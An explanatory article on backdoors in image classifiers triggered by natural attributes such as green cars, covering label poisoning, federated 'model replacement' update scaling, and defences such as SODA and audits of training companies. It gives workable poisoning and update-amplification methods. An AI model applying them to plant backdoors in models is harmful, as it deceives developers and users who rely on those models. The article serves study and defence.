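# Image-classifier backdoors triggered by natural attributes and rare groups of images

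## What an attribute-triggered backdoor is and how its cost is counted

An attribute-triggered backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in an image classifier during training. The classifier then gives a label of the attacker's choosing to images with some natural attribute, such as green paint on a car, and handles other images about as well as an honestly trained one. Nobody has to alter an image to set off the fault, because the attribute is already part of the scene. The attribute is the backdoor's *trigger*, the true class of the attacked images (here, cars) is the *victim class*, and the wrong label the attacker wants for them (such as "frog" or "bird") is the *target label*. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted such faults for green cars and cars with racing stripes and called them "semantic backdoors", a name later papers often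 use. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* that these backdoors have still been studied much less than those with artificial trigger patterns.

### How false labels plant a backdoor

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a function with a fixed structure and a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes the pixels of an image and outputs a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label. The network is trained on images that people have labeled. A loss function gives each image a penalty, called the loss, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the image's label. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss on a small batch of images, then moves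 all the parameters a small step that way. It repeats this for each batch, over many passes through the training set. The developer then checks the network's accuracy on held-out images, which were not used in training.

Nothing in this procedure tests whether a label is true. Suppose that a training set holds *n* clean images and *m* poisoned images, meaning images that the attacker has added or relabelled. Training then lowers a sum of two parts, which Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) write out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*:

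total loss = loss of the *n* clean images on their true labels + loss of the *m* poisoned images on the target label

If the poisoned images are green cars labelled "frog", the network can reach a low total loss only by classifying them as "frog" and the thousands of cars in other colours as "car". Car shape alone cannot separate the two groups, but car shape combined with greenness can, so training tends to strengthen that combination as evidence for "frog". A large network could instead memorize the poisoned images one by one, which would leave other green cars unaffected, so researchers test a backdoor on images that were not in the training set.

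The false labels help make this attack effective. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found the standard attack ineffective when the poisoned images kept their correct labels. They argue that, for the attack to work, poisoned images must be hard to classify without the trigger. A correctly labelled green car is easy to classify from its shape, so the network can learn to classify it without relying on the colour.

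A developer may see little sign of a backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to misread handwritten digits whenever one pixel in the corner was bright. Its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a network without the backdoor, yet it gave the intended wrong label to more than 99.9% of the digits with the bright pixel. In a second network, for road signs, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was in the image.

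### Patterns, objects and attributes

The bright pixel is a *pixel-pattern trigger*, an artificial mark that the attacker must write into the digital image when the model is used. To do this, the attacker needs access to the system somewhere between the camera and the classifier.

An attacker without that access can place an object in front of the camera. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing sunglasses, bandanas and stickers. This method doesn't require editing the digital image, but somebody has to bring the object to the scene.

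With an *attribute trigger*, the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants the road-sign recognizer in cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Without a backdoor, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor triggered by the advertisement would work in every car that runs the model, with no further effort. The attacker gives up some control, however, because a naturally occurring attribute also triggers the backdoor for people who know nothing about it.

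Accessories are hard to classify in this scheme, and papers disagree about them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns as a semantic trigger, because nobody edits the digital image. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also list glasses as semantic. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, classify objects that the attacker brings along as "physical" backdoors. It seems more useful to classify an accessory by who put it there, so that the same glasses count as a placed object when an attacker puts them on for the camera and as an attribute when an ordinary customer wears them.

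Berta and colleagues use "semantic backdoor" for another kind of attack, in which the attacker enlarges one class with natural images from outside the classifier's task. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, has no obvious place for attribute triggers because it describes backdoor attacks as needing control of both the training and test data.

### The formal definition

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, describe a backdoor attacker by a target label *t*, a key *k* (a particular pair of reading glasses, for instance) and a function that turns the key into the set of inputs meant to fool the model. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, call that function *G* and define a semantic backdoor by two conditions on it and the key:

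- *k* is a natural feature of the inputs;
- *G* does not modify the input.

*G* therefore only selects existing images. For the key "green car", *G*(*k*) is the set of images that show green cars. The attacker puts some of these into the training set with the label *t*, and any other image from the same set will then work as an attack. The definition requires unaltered images both in training and in use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let the attacker add the trigger to ordinary training images when too few already have it, as long as nobody has to alter an image once the model is in use.

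The *attack success rate* is the probability that the model gives the label *t* to an image from *G*(*k*). In practice it is the share of test images with the trigger that get the target label. Its baseline is not always zero, because a model without a backdoor makes some of the same mistakes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this baseline for a pixel-pattern trigger by training on clean labels. They found that 6.1% of the dogs were classified as cats, but only 0.1% of the trucks as deer. A success rate of 6% would therefore be evidence of a backdoor for trucks classified as deer, but not for dogs classified as cats. Images whose true class is already the target also raise the rate, which is presumably why Wenger and colleagues report 10% for models that recognize ten people and have no backdoor.

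Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add the condition that inputs with the trigger should be a small part of all inputs. They divide the model's work into a main task, giving the true label to inputs without the trigger, and a backdoor task, giving the attacker's label to inputs with it. The two tasks don't conflict when the trigger is a pixel pattern that no natural image contains, but they do when it is an attribute such as a car being green. The developer wants green cars classified too, and the correct label for them is "car" in the main task and "frog" in the backdoor task. No model can be right on both, which is why such inputs should be rare.

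A backdoor is harder to notice in test accuracy when its trigger is rare. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them cars. If 10 of the cars are green, a backdoor triggered by green cars that works every time lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. If the trigger is "a car with visible wheels" and 900 cars fit, the loss can reach 9 points. Rarity should also help during training, because every clean green car labelled "car" trains the model against the backdoor. For attacks on groups of natural inputs, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, call the rise in error inside the group "target damage" and the rise outside it "collateral damage".

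### Who plants the backdoor

Some attackers can only add data. Chen and colleagues describe an insider on a data-collection team who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Jagielski and colleagues describe an attacker who spreads poisoned examples where developers will later collect them along with a lot of clean data. Such attackers can add as many mislabelled green cars as they can photograph and slip in, but they cannot remove the correctly labelled ones.

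Other attackers leave the images alone and change labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, argue that crowd-sourced annotation makes this possible. Anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled the more than 14 million images of the ImageNet dataset, and a few of them acting together could submit false labels without standing out. In their experiment, Jha, Hayase and Oh flipped 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reached a success rate of 99.4%. Their trigger was a pixel pattern that no training image contained, so they had to search for labels that would steer training along the same path as a conventionally backdoored network. An attribute trigger makes that search unnecessary, because the dataset already has green cars to relabel. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker of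 this kind, who can alter some labels but has no access to the model and doesn't know its design. Such an attacker can poison only as many images as there are green cars in the dataset.

A third opening is federated learning, in which many participants train copies of one model on data that they keep to themselves. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging. In each round, a central server sends the current parameters to a random selection of participants, such as phones. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, often for several passes, and returns the resulting parameters. The server averages these, weighting each participant's by its number of training examples, so a participant with 600 of the round's 6,000 examples counts for a tenth of the new model.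 The next round starts from that average.

Averaging dilutes each participant's contribution, including any backdoor. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a malicious participant who can do more than supply false labels. This attacker controls the local data, the learning rate and the number of training passes, and can alter the parameters before sending them, for instance by magnifying the change so that it survives averaging. By design, the server has no access to the data or training behind an update.

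A dishonest model provider is the least constrained attacker. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer sends a dataset and a network design to a cloud service, or downloads a finished model, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on images the customer has held back. The provider may add images, change the training settings or write the parameters by hand. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov study a more limited attacker, who supplies only the code that computes the loss. This code creates poisoned examples while the customer trains the model, and the attacker never sees the data or the finished model.

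The best way to measure an attacker's effort depends on their access. People who supply or relabel data affect the model only through the training set, so the number of images they corrupt is a fair measure. A provider or a federated participant can train on the same few green cars repeatedly, or amplify the resulting change to the model, so an image count is not very informative. Studies of federated learning usually report the share of participants the attacker controls instead.

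### Three measures of cost

In *centralized training*, where one party trains one model on one pooled dataset, three measures describe how much an attacker has poisoned. The *poison count* is the number of poisoned images. The *poison share* is that count divided by the total number of training images. Wenger and colleagues call this the injection rate, *m*/(*n* + *m*), for *m* poisoned and *n* clean images. The *group-relative rate* is the poison count divided by the number of clean training images in the attacked group.

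Suppose a training set of 50,000 images includes 100 clean green cars and 50 green cars labelled "frog". The poisoned images are only 0.1% of the set, but there are half as many of them as clean green cars. The table gives variations of this example, all with 50 poisoned images.

| Invented case | Poison share | Group-relative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images; the group is the 100 clean green cars | 0.1% | 50% |
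| 5,000,000 images; the group is the 100 clean green cars | 0.001% | 50% |
| 50,000 images; the group is all 5,000 clean cars | 0.1% | 1% |

Adding unrelated pictures to the dataset cuts the poisoned share a hundredfold, but the attacker still faces the same number of correctly labelled green cars. The last row describes the same attack as the first but defines the group more broadly, so a group-relative rate means little without a definition of the group.

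Published figures for the share can mislead in the same way when training sets differ greatly in size. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000, or roughly 0.008%, for a success rate above 90%. Wenger and colleagues report that their attacks needed poisoned images to make up 15–25% of the training data. They used only about 430 clean photographs, so a 25% share was about 140 poisoned ones. That share is about 3,000 times the one Chen and colleagues needed, but the number of poisoned images is only about three times as large.

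Relabelling an image adds a poisoned image and removes a clean one, so both counts in the group-relative rate change. If an annotator relabels 50 of 100 green cars, 50 clean images remain and the rate is 100%, not 50%. Relabelling all 100 leaves no clean images, so the rate has no finite value.

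## Green cars and racing stripes in federated learning

Bagdasaryan and colleagues posted their attack in 2018 and published it in 2020 at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference. They wanted a federated classifier to label certain cars as birds and classify everything else correctly. The attack is strong mostly because the attacker can alter the parameters it sends back to the server.

### The three triggers

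The experiment used CIFAR-10, which labels images by class but not by colour or background. Bagdasaryan and colleagues picked out three groups of cars by hand: 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes, and 12 cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The target label was "bird" each time. They kept three images from each group for testing, which left the attacker 27, 18 or 9 to train on.

The experiment divided the 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 simulated participants, so each had a different mix of classes. Each round, the server picked ten participants at random. The honest ones each trained a copy of the model, a small version of the ResNet-18 network, for two passes over their own images.

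Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the training images among participants at random, except that only the attacker received images with the trigger. No honest participant trained on a green car labelled "car", so the group-relative rate had no finite value. They say that the attack also works when honest participants have similar images, but that the backdoor then fades faster. Some later work also kept trigger images from honest participants. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) describes doing this for cars in front of striped walls.

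The attacker trained on 640 ordinary images, the same number as each other participant, plus the trigger images. Each batch of 64 images included 20 poisoned ones, with a little random noise added to help the network generalize. The correctly labelled images in the batch helped the network learn the difference between a green car and any other car. The attacker trained for up to six passes, or 60 batches, which would show the network 1,200 poisoned images, counting repeats. Each of the 27 green cars could appear about 44 times in a round, and each of the nine striped walls about 133 times.

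### Model replacement

The attacker now has a backdoored model, but the server will average it with nine honest ones. The server computes the next shared model, *G*′, from the current one, *G*, as follows:

*G*′ = *G* + (η/*n*) × [(*L*₁ − *G*) + (*L*₂ − *G*) + … + (*L*ₘ − *G*)]

*L*₁ to *L*ₘ are the models that the *m* chosen participants return, and *n* is the number of participants in the whole system. The global learning rate η controls how far the shared model moves in a round. Each difference *L* − *G* is one participant's update, calculated by subtracting each parameter in *G* from its counterpart in *L*.

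All updates have equal weight here, whereas McMahan and colleagues weighted them by number of training examples. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed* that equal weights stop an attacker from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

In this experiment *n* was 100, *m* was 10 and η was 1, so the server multiplied every update by 1/100. An attacker who submitted the backdoored model *X* unchanged would move the shared model only a hundredth of the way from *G* to *X*.

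To do better, the attacker works backwards from the result it wants, which is *G*′ = *X*. Let *S* be the model that the attacker submits and *H* the sum of the nine honest updates. The formula becomes

*X* = *G* + (η/*n*) × [*H* + (*S* − *G*)]

Subtracting *G* from both sides, multiplying by *n*/η and rearranging gives

*S* = *G* + (*n*/η) × (*X* − *G*) − *H*

The attacker cannot see *H*. Once the shared model is close to its final state, however, the honest updates pull in different directions and mostly cancel, so *H* is near zero and the attacker can leave it out:

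*S* ≈ *G* + (*n*/η) × (*X* − *G*)

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this *model replacement*. The attacker multiplies its update by *n*/η, here 100/1, to undo the server's division by 100. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.52 in the backdoored one. The attacker submits 0.50 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.50. The server divides the difference of 2.00 by 100 and adds the result to 0.50, which gives 0.52. Without the scaling, the new value would be 0.5002.

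Because the approximate *S* leaves out *H*, putting it back into the first formula gives a new shared model of *X* + (η/*n*) × *H*. This is the backdoored model plus the honest participants' usual contribution for that round. Early in training this contribution is large and can overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested how the timing of the attack affects the backdoor's survival in a next-word prediction model, the other system they attacked. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds tended to vanish quickly, while those planted near the end of training lasted a long time.

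The factor is 100, even though the server averages only ten models, because the global learning rate is low. With η = 1, the server moves only a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten. With η = 10, it would move all the way, and a factor of 10 would be enough. An attacker who knows neither *n* nor η can raise the factor from round to round and check how well the backdoor works. Values below 100 still gave high success rates in the word predictor, so the factor needn't be exact.

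An update scaled up a hundredfold should be easy to notice, and a server can weaken the attack with norm clipping, which limits the size of each update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed a server that uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the combined update but not the individual ones. This protects participants' privacy but also prevents the server from finding out who sent an abnormal update.

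### Success and decay

In the simplest test, the server picked one attacker in one round. The backdoor's success rate in the shared model, which the paper calls backdoor accuracy, immediately rose to almost 100%, then gradually declined over the remaining 95 rounds. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared this with a plain data-poisoning attack, in which the attacker trains on the same poisoned images but submits the result without scaling it. One round of this planted no backdoor, as one would expect when an update has a weight of only one hundredth.

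The backdoor's success rate declined unevenly, dropping soon after the attack and then partly recovering, although the attacker had left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate. With small steps, the attacker finds a backdoored model very close to the current one, in a region where most neighbouring models have no backdoor. Honest participants take larger steps and move the shared model away from that point, but it has already shifted in the backdoor's direction and often settles on another backdoored model. When the researchers lowered the attacker's initial learning rate much further, to 0.0001, the dip and recovery disappeared.

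They also let attackers take part whenever the server happened to pick them, and averaged the success rate over 100 rounds. An attacker using model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. With 100 participants, the server would on average pick the first attacker's one participant about ten times in 100 rounds and the second attacker's 20 participants about 200 times in total, so model replacement needed roughly a twentieth as many poisoned updates.

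The striped-wall backdoor worked better and lasted longer than the green-car backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that green cars are closer to the honest participants' data, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite that backdoor.

Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, planted the striped-wall backdoor by model replacement and then removed one class of image at a time from the honest participants' data. The backdoor lasted much longer without the other cars and faded sooner without the birds, while removing other classes made little difference. They attribute this to the network representing a car by a striped wall much as it represents any other car. Each time an honest participant trains on a car labelled "car", the update also pushes the striped-wall cars back towards "car". Training on birds has the opposite effect because they carry the attacker's target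 label.

Dai and Li also repeated all three backdoors on a server with norm clipping, where the attacker had to poison 230 rounds in a row. They counted how many rounds the success rate stayed above 50% after the poisoning stopped. With the ordinary baseline attack, the striped wall lasted 205 rounds, the green cars 74 and the racing stripes 70. The wall also lasted longest with each of the three more elaborate attacks they tried. A fixed pixel pattern lasted 912 rounds after only 40 rounds of poisoning. This fits the same account, since no honest participant has images that resemble a car with an artificial mark on it.

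This makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't quite settle it. Dai and Li removed images only in the striped-wall case, so they showed that ordinary cars wear a backdoor away, but not that they do so faster for green cars. They also note that the walls look much the same from one photograph to the next, while the racing stripes vary in colour and position. Green cars presumably vary too, in shade and in how much of the paint is visible. A uniform trigger should be easier to learn and keep, whatever the honest participants have in their data.

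### Three test images

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured all the success rates they report for cars on the three images per group that they had held back. They randomly rotated and cropped these to make 1,000 test images and counted how many the model classified as birds.

Jagielski and colleagues object that the attack targets a specific set of images, and that nobody tested it on held-out green cars to see whether it generalizes. Taken literally, the second claim is wrong, because the attacker never trained on the three test cars. But three cars are a very small sample for judging whether the backdoor works on a new green car. The 1,000 rotated or cropped versions of their photographs still show the same cars in the same paint and light, so they mostly measure whether the backdoor survives a change of framing.

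Three test images can establish little about how reliably a backdoor works. Suppose that it works on only 37% of green cars. The probability that it would cause three randomly drawn cars to all be misclassified is 0.37³, or about 5%. A perfect score on three images therefore does not rule out, at the usual 5% significance level, a backdoor that fails on most green cars. The uncertainty is arguably worst for the striped wall. If those photographs look much alike, the three test images may closely resemble the nine in training, and a network could do well on them without learning anything general about striped walls.

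However, Jagielski and colleagues go too far when their table comparing the attack with their own lists it as one that does not generalize, because the test was too small to show whether it does. The test's size also doesn't affect the comparison between model replacement and data poisoning, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues scored both on the same images.

Later tests were often no stricter. *PRECAD* (2021) reports results for the striped wall on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of four images, the only test-set images with that feature. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin, another federated attack, used the same dataset for poisoned training and for testing.

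Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) give better evidence in *Beyond Corner Patches* that natural-looking triggers generalize in federated learning. They trained a hair-colour classifier in which sunglasses triggered the label "black hair", and tested it on photographs held out from training. One of their attacks followed Bagdasaryan and colleagues but left out the scaling. When two of the eight participants were malicious, this attack succeeded on 77% of the test images with one network design and 92% with another. However, an AI image editor added the sunglasses to both the training and test photographs. Real sunglasses may vary more, and green paint on a car is a different kind of feature.

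### An attacker who only supplies data

Somebody who slips images into a company's training set can't use model replacement, because they have no update to multiply. They also don't need it, because the scaling is meant to undo the averaging of separately trained models, and centralized training has no such averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that data poisoning alone immediately breaks an older form of distributed training in which the server applies every participant's update directly to the shared model. Data poisoning was therefore weak in their experiment largely because they tested it in federated learning.

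For the same reason, the 20% should be read as a share of participants, not of training images. Each of those participants had every available trigger image. The 27 green cars are about 0.05% of the dataset's 50,000 images, and giving copies to 20 participants creates no new images.

Data poisoning can also work well in federated learning when the attackers have more images. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) describes a second study, in which two of ten participants each had 300 mislabelled photographs among their 1,000, showing people with edited-in masks or sunglasses. In the simpler of its two set-ups, these participants trained on ordinary classification losses, with no special measures to strengthen the backdoor. The average success rate on separate test images ranged from 85% to almost 100%, depending on the accessory, its colour and the target label. An attacker who could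 change the data on those two devices, but not the training software, could have done much the same. But the poisoned images made up 6% of all training data, more than a hundred times the share that 27 green cars would have in CIFAR-10.

A data supplier also can't control how often each image appears in training, whereas the federated attacker filled 20 of every 64 places in a batch with poisoned images. If a developer mixed 27 poisoned images into 50,000 clean ones and drew random batches of 64, a poisoned image would appear in about one batch in 29. Matching the federated attacker's proportion would take about 22,700 poisoned images. A centralized attack doesn't necessarily need that many, because the developer makes many passes over the data and each pass includes the poisoned images. But given the difference in proportions, success with 27 images in the federated experiment is not evidence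 that 27 would be enough elsewhere.

The exclusive data split matters most because it left no correctly labelled green cars in the training data. An annotator could reproduce this by relabelling every green car in CIFAR-10, but an attacker who can only add images has to outweigh the correctly labelled ones. This experiment couldn't measure how many poisoned images that takes, so the answer has to come from experiments in centralized training.

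## Relabelled attributes and added categories in centralized training

Sun and colleagues applied the green-car attack to centralized training by changing only labels. They chose attributes by hand in six image datasets and picked the target labels at random. They then gave the target label to every training image with the attribute and trained networks on the relabelled data.

### Twelve relabelled attributes

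Besides CIFAR-10, the experiment used German road signs (GTSRB), small greyscale pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten digits on colourful photographic backgrounds (MNIST-M), hand signs for letters in American Sign Language (ASL) and pictures of 101 kinds of object (Caltech-101). Sun and colleagues do not report how many images they relabelled in any of these datasets, so the poison count and poison share of all twelve attacks are unknown. The last two columns of the table compare each network's accuracy with that of a network trained on correct labels.

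| Dataset | Attribute | Victim class | Target label | Success rate | Accuracy | Accuracy without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Green car | Car | Frog | 100% | 85% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Car by a vertically striped wall | Car | Truck | 100% | 86% | 88% |
| GTSRB | Sign on a dark background | Turn left | 20 km/h limit | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| GTSRB | Sign on a dark background | Keep left | End of speed limit | 90% | 97% | 98% |
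| Fashion-MNIST | Horizontal stripes | T-shirt | Pullover | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plaid | Shirt | Coat | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST-M | Blue background | Digit 8 | Digit 3 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| MNIST-M | Black background | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| ASL | Good lighting | Sign A | Sign E | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASL | Poor lighting | Sign Z | Sign L | 100% | 100% | 100% |
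| Caltech-101 | Black-and-white picture | Brain | Garfield | 100% | 83% | 85% |
| Caltech-101 | Standing on grass | Kangaroo | Face | 100% | 82% | 85% |

The CIFAR-10 rows are for ResNet-18. In the larger ResNet-50, the green-car backdoor again worked every time, and the striped-wall backdoor worked 83% of the time.

Sun and colleagues use the digit 8 on a blue background as their worked example. Their network classifies it as a 3 in 98.3% of cases, with 98.2% accuracy on clean images. Other digits on blue backgrounds kept their correct labels, so the network had to learn a combination of shape and colour, as with green cars.

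Some of the success rates seem to rest on very few test images. Sun and colleagues do not give the numbers, but when they test different defences, the green-car rate changes only in steps of 1/7, the striped-wall rate in steps of 1/6 and the blue-background rate in steps of 1/59. This would fit tests on 7 cars, 6 cars and 59 digits. A perfect score on seven cars is weak evidence, as it was with the three test cars in the federated experiment, because a backdoor that works on only two-thirds of green cars could still produce it. The result for the digits is much firmer because it apparently rests on 59 images.

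The green-car network was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the clean one, and misclassified green cars can explain only a small part of that drop. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, so misclassifying even 30 green cars would lower accuracy by only 0.3 points. The rest may be due to chance, since accuracy also varies somewhat between training runs without a backdoor.

Some of these attributes don't seem rare, such as a kangaroo on grass or a hand sign photographed in good light. If most of the kangaroos in the dataset stand on grass, the attack comes close to relabelling the whole class, and a developer who checked accuracy for each class would notice. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would be more likely to miss it, because Caltech-101 has about 9,000 pictures and some of its classes have only 40.

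As in the federated experiment, the training data contained no correctly labelled green cars. The experiment therefore shows that false labels are enough to plant the backdoor in centralized training, but not how many are needed or what happens when an annotator mislabels only half of the green cars.

### How SODA finds and repairs a backdoor

Sun and colleagues also designed a defence, SODA, for someone who has received a trained network from a third party. This defender can read the network's parameters and has a small set of clean images, which need not include any with the trigger. In the experiments, this set was 5% as large as the training set.

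SODA starts from the idea that a backdoor depends on particular neurons. In a network with the green-car backdoor, neurons that respond to greenness and to wheels might jointly raise the score for "frog" when they should raise the score for "car". To find such neurons, SODA changes the value of one neuron at a time in the last hidden layer and measures the effect on the score of each class. For a neuron with value *x* and a class *c* with score *y*, the effect is

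CA = | E[*y*] − E[*y* | do(*x* = *x*′)] |, where *x*′ = *ax* + *b*

E is the average over a set of clean images, and "do" means the defender sets the neuron's value directly. Sun and colleagues call CA the neuron's causal attribution. They set *a* and *b* to 1, which adds 1 to the neuron's existing value.

Adding a constant is useful because the neurons behind a backdoor may stay at zero on every clean image. Switching such a neuron off would change nothing, whereas adding 1 shows what it would do if it became active. Where the neuron feeds directly into the class scores, adding 1 changes each score by the weight of its connection to the neuron, so SODA in effect compares the weights that lead to each class.

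Sun and colleagues checked this step on their 14 backdoored networks, using images with the trigger to identify the neurons that were unusually active for the backdoor. SODA, which used only clean images, selected 90% of these neurons and 27% of those that were unusually active only for clean images. A standard method for estimating influence selected 63% of the first group and 76% of the second.

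SODA then looks for the target label. For each class, it lists the causal attributions of all the neurons and calculates how well the list correlates with the average list for the other classes. A class with an unusually low correlation is the suspected target. In the digit example, the correlation was 0.45 for the digit 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for every other digit.

SODA then looks for the victim class by feeding in clean images of every other class and comparing their average scores for the suspected target. An ordinary 8 shares its shape with the relabelled 8s, so it should score higher for "3" than other digits do. The 8s scored highest, at 1.67, but the 5s were fairly close at 1.08. Some classes look alike, so when SODA finds several candidates, it discards any that the target class also resembles.

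To repair the network, SODA needs images that trigger the backdoor, but the defender has none. SODA makes substitutes by gradually changing the pixels of clean victim-class images to raise the score for the target label. It then trains the network for a few passes on the clean images and about 100 of these substitutes, which keep their original labels. An extra term in the loss penalizes the network for giving the substitutes the target label. This training adjusts only the weights connected to the suspicious neurons, so that the rest of the network keeps working as before.

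SODA found all 14 backdoors, identified the correct victim class and target label for each, and flagged none of the seven clean networks. It took less than three minutes per network. Repair reduced every backdoor's success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by 2 points on average. The largest loss was nearly 5 points, in the ResNet-50 with the green-car backdoor. In the network that misread 2s on black backgrounds, repair raised accuracy from 95% to 97%, which suggests that the false labels had also caused some errors on images the attack didn't target.

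Older detectors did badly on the same networks. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for an unusually small pattern that makes the network classify other images as the target class. It passed 13 of the 14 backdoored networks as clean, named the wrong target for the other one, and flagged three clean networks as backdoored. These results would be expected if it depends on the trigger being small, since green paint or a striped wall has no fixed size.

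Sun and colleagues also tried to hide a backdoor from SODA by adding a term to the training loss that made the last layer respond more uniformly to different images. SODA missed the backdoor only when this term had so much weight that the network's accuracy fell below 22%. An attacker who can only change labels could not add this term.

### A foreign category inside a class

Berta and colleagues study an attacker who adds pictures of something the classifier was never meant to recognize, without changing the existing images or labels. For one network, the "horse" class in the training data also contained pictures of fruit and vegetables.

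The added pictures came from CIFAR-100, a dataset the same size as CIFAR-10 but with 100 narrower classes, grouped into 20 superclasses such as "fruit and vegetables". For each poisoned network, Berta and colleagues picked a CIFAR-10 class at random and added all the images from a randomly chosen superclass to it. They excluded the superclass that a clean network was most likely to assign to that class.

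They do not state the poison share, but it follows from the sizes of the datasets. A superclass has five classes with 500 training images each, or 2,500 in total, so the share is

2,500 / (50,000 + 2,500) ≈ 4.8%

If "all the images" includes the superclass's 500 test images, the share is 3,000 / 53,000, or about 5.7%. The proportion is much higher within the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of horses, so adding the superclass's 2,500 training images would make fruit and vegetables a third of the enlarged class. The group-relative rate has no finite value, because the clean dataset contains no fruit or vegetables.

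The backdoor worked on 90% of the foreign images on average, while the poisoned networks classified 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Clean networks gave the same images the target label about as often as chance. Berta and colleagues also trained networks to recognize 100 people and added another person's photographs to one of the 100 classes. That backdoor worked 96% of the time. In a door-access system, it would let a stranger in as an employee.

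However, the trigger was not very specific. Many of the CIFAR-10 networks also assigned foreign images from other categories to the poisoned class. These networks seem to have learned partly to recognize fruit and partly to put anything unfamiliar into that class.

### Why adding differs from relabelling

A green car looks much like thousands of correctly labelled cars, so to learn the backdoor, a network must make an exception within a class it otherwise learns well. Fruit looks like none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so no correctly labelled image conflicts with the false label, and the network only has to learn to include a second kind of picture in the "horse" class. The fruit backdoor is presumably easier to learn, although neither study compares the two attacks with the same number of poisoned images.

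The attacks also differ in how easily a developer can notice them. A network that classifies green cars as frogs makes a mistake on its main task, which a test set with enough green cars will reveal. Apples have no correct label in CIFAR-10, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't include them. The developer would have to test the network on images it was never meant to receive, and even a clean network would give each of those images one of the CIFAR-10 labels.

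Unlike an annotator, an attacker who adds a foreign category can collect as many pictures as they like, but getting them into the training set is difficult. Berta and colleagues think that publishing poisoned data is unlikely to work, because the pictures have nothing to do with the classifier's task. They therefore assume that the attacker is the company that trains the model.

### Auditing a training company

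Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer-protection authority that wants to know whether such a company plants backdoors. The authority poses as a customer, hands over a dataset and a training recipe, and inspects the model it gets back. It can't detect a backdoor just by training the same model itself and comparing the two, because even two runs without a backdoor never give exactly the same result. They start from different random parameters and use the images in a different order, and parallel computing adds small numerical differences.

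The authority therefore first finds out how much honest models differ. In the main experiments, it trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones, each with a foreign category of the authority's choosing. It then gives the suspect model θ a score:

*s*(θ) = median of *d*(θ, θ₁), *d*(θ, θ₂), …, *d*(θ, θ₁₄)

Here θ₁ to θ₁₄ are the clean models and *d* measures the distance between two models. If the score is above a threshold, the authority concludes that the suspect has a backdoor. It chooses the threshold that best separates the clean and poisoned models in its own pool, meaning the one with the highest Youden's J. This is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing gives a J of 0, and a perfect test gives 1.

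To measure the distance between two models, the authority runs both on the same images. For each image, it computes the cosine distance between the two models' lists of class scores. The cosine distance is zero when the lists are proportional and grows as they diverge. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these values over all the images, so it is large when the models' scores are similar for some images and very different for others.

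Berta and colleagues tested the audit by treating each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect and using the other 27 to set the threshold. With CIFAR-10's ordinary test images, the audit classified 26 of the 28 models correctly. It classified all 28 correctly when they had gone through adversarial training, training on images with small changes chosen to raise the loss. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, it classified 26 correctly with ordinary training and 28 or 26 with adversarial training, depending on the size of the changes. Berta and colleagues conclude that an authority should ask the company to use adversarial training.

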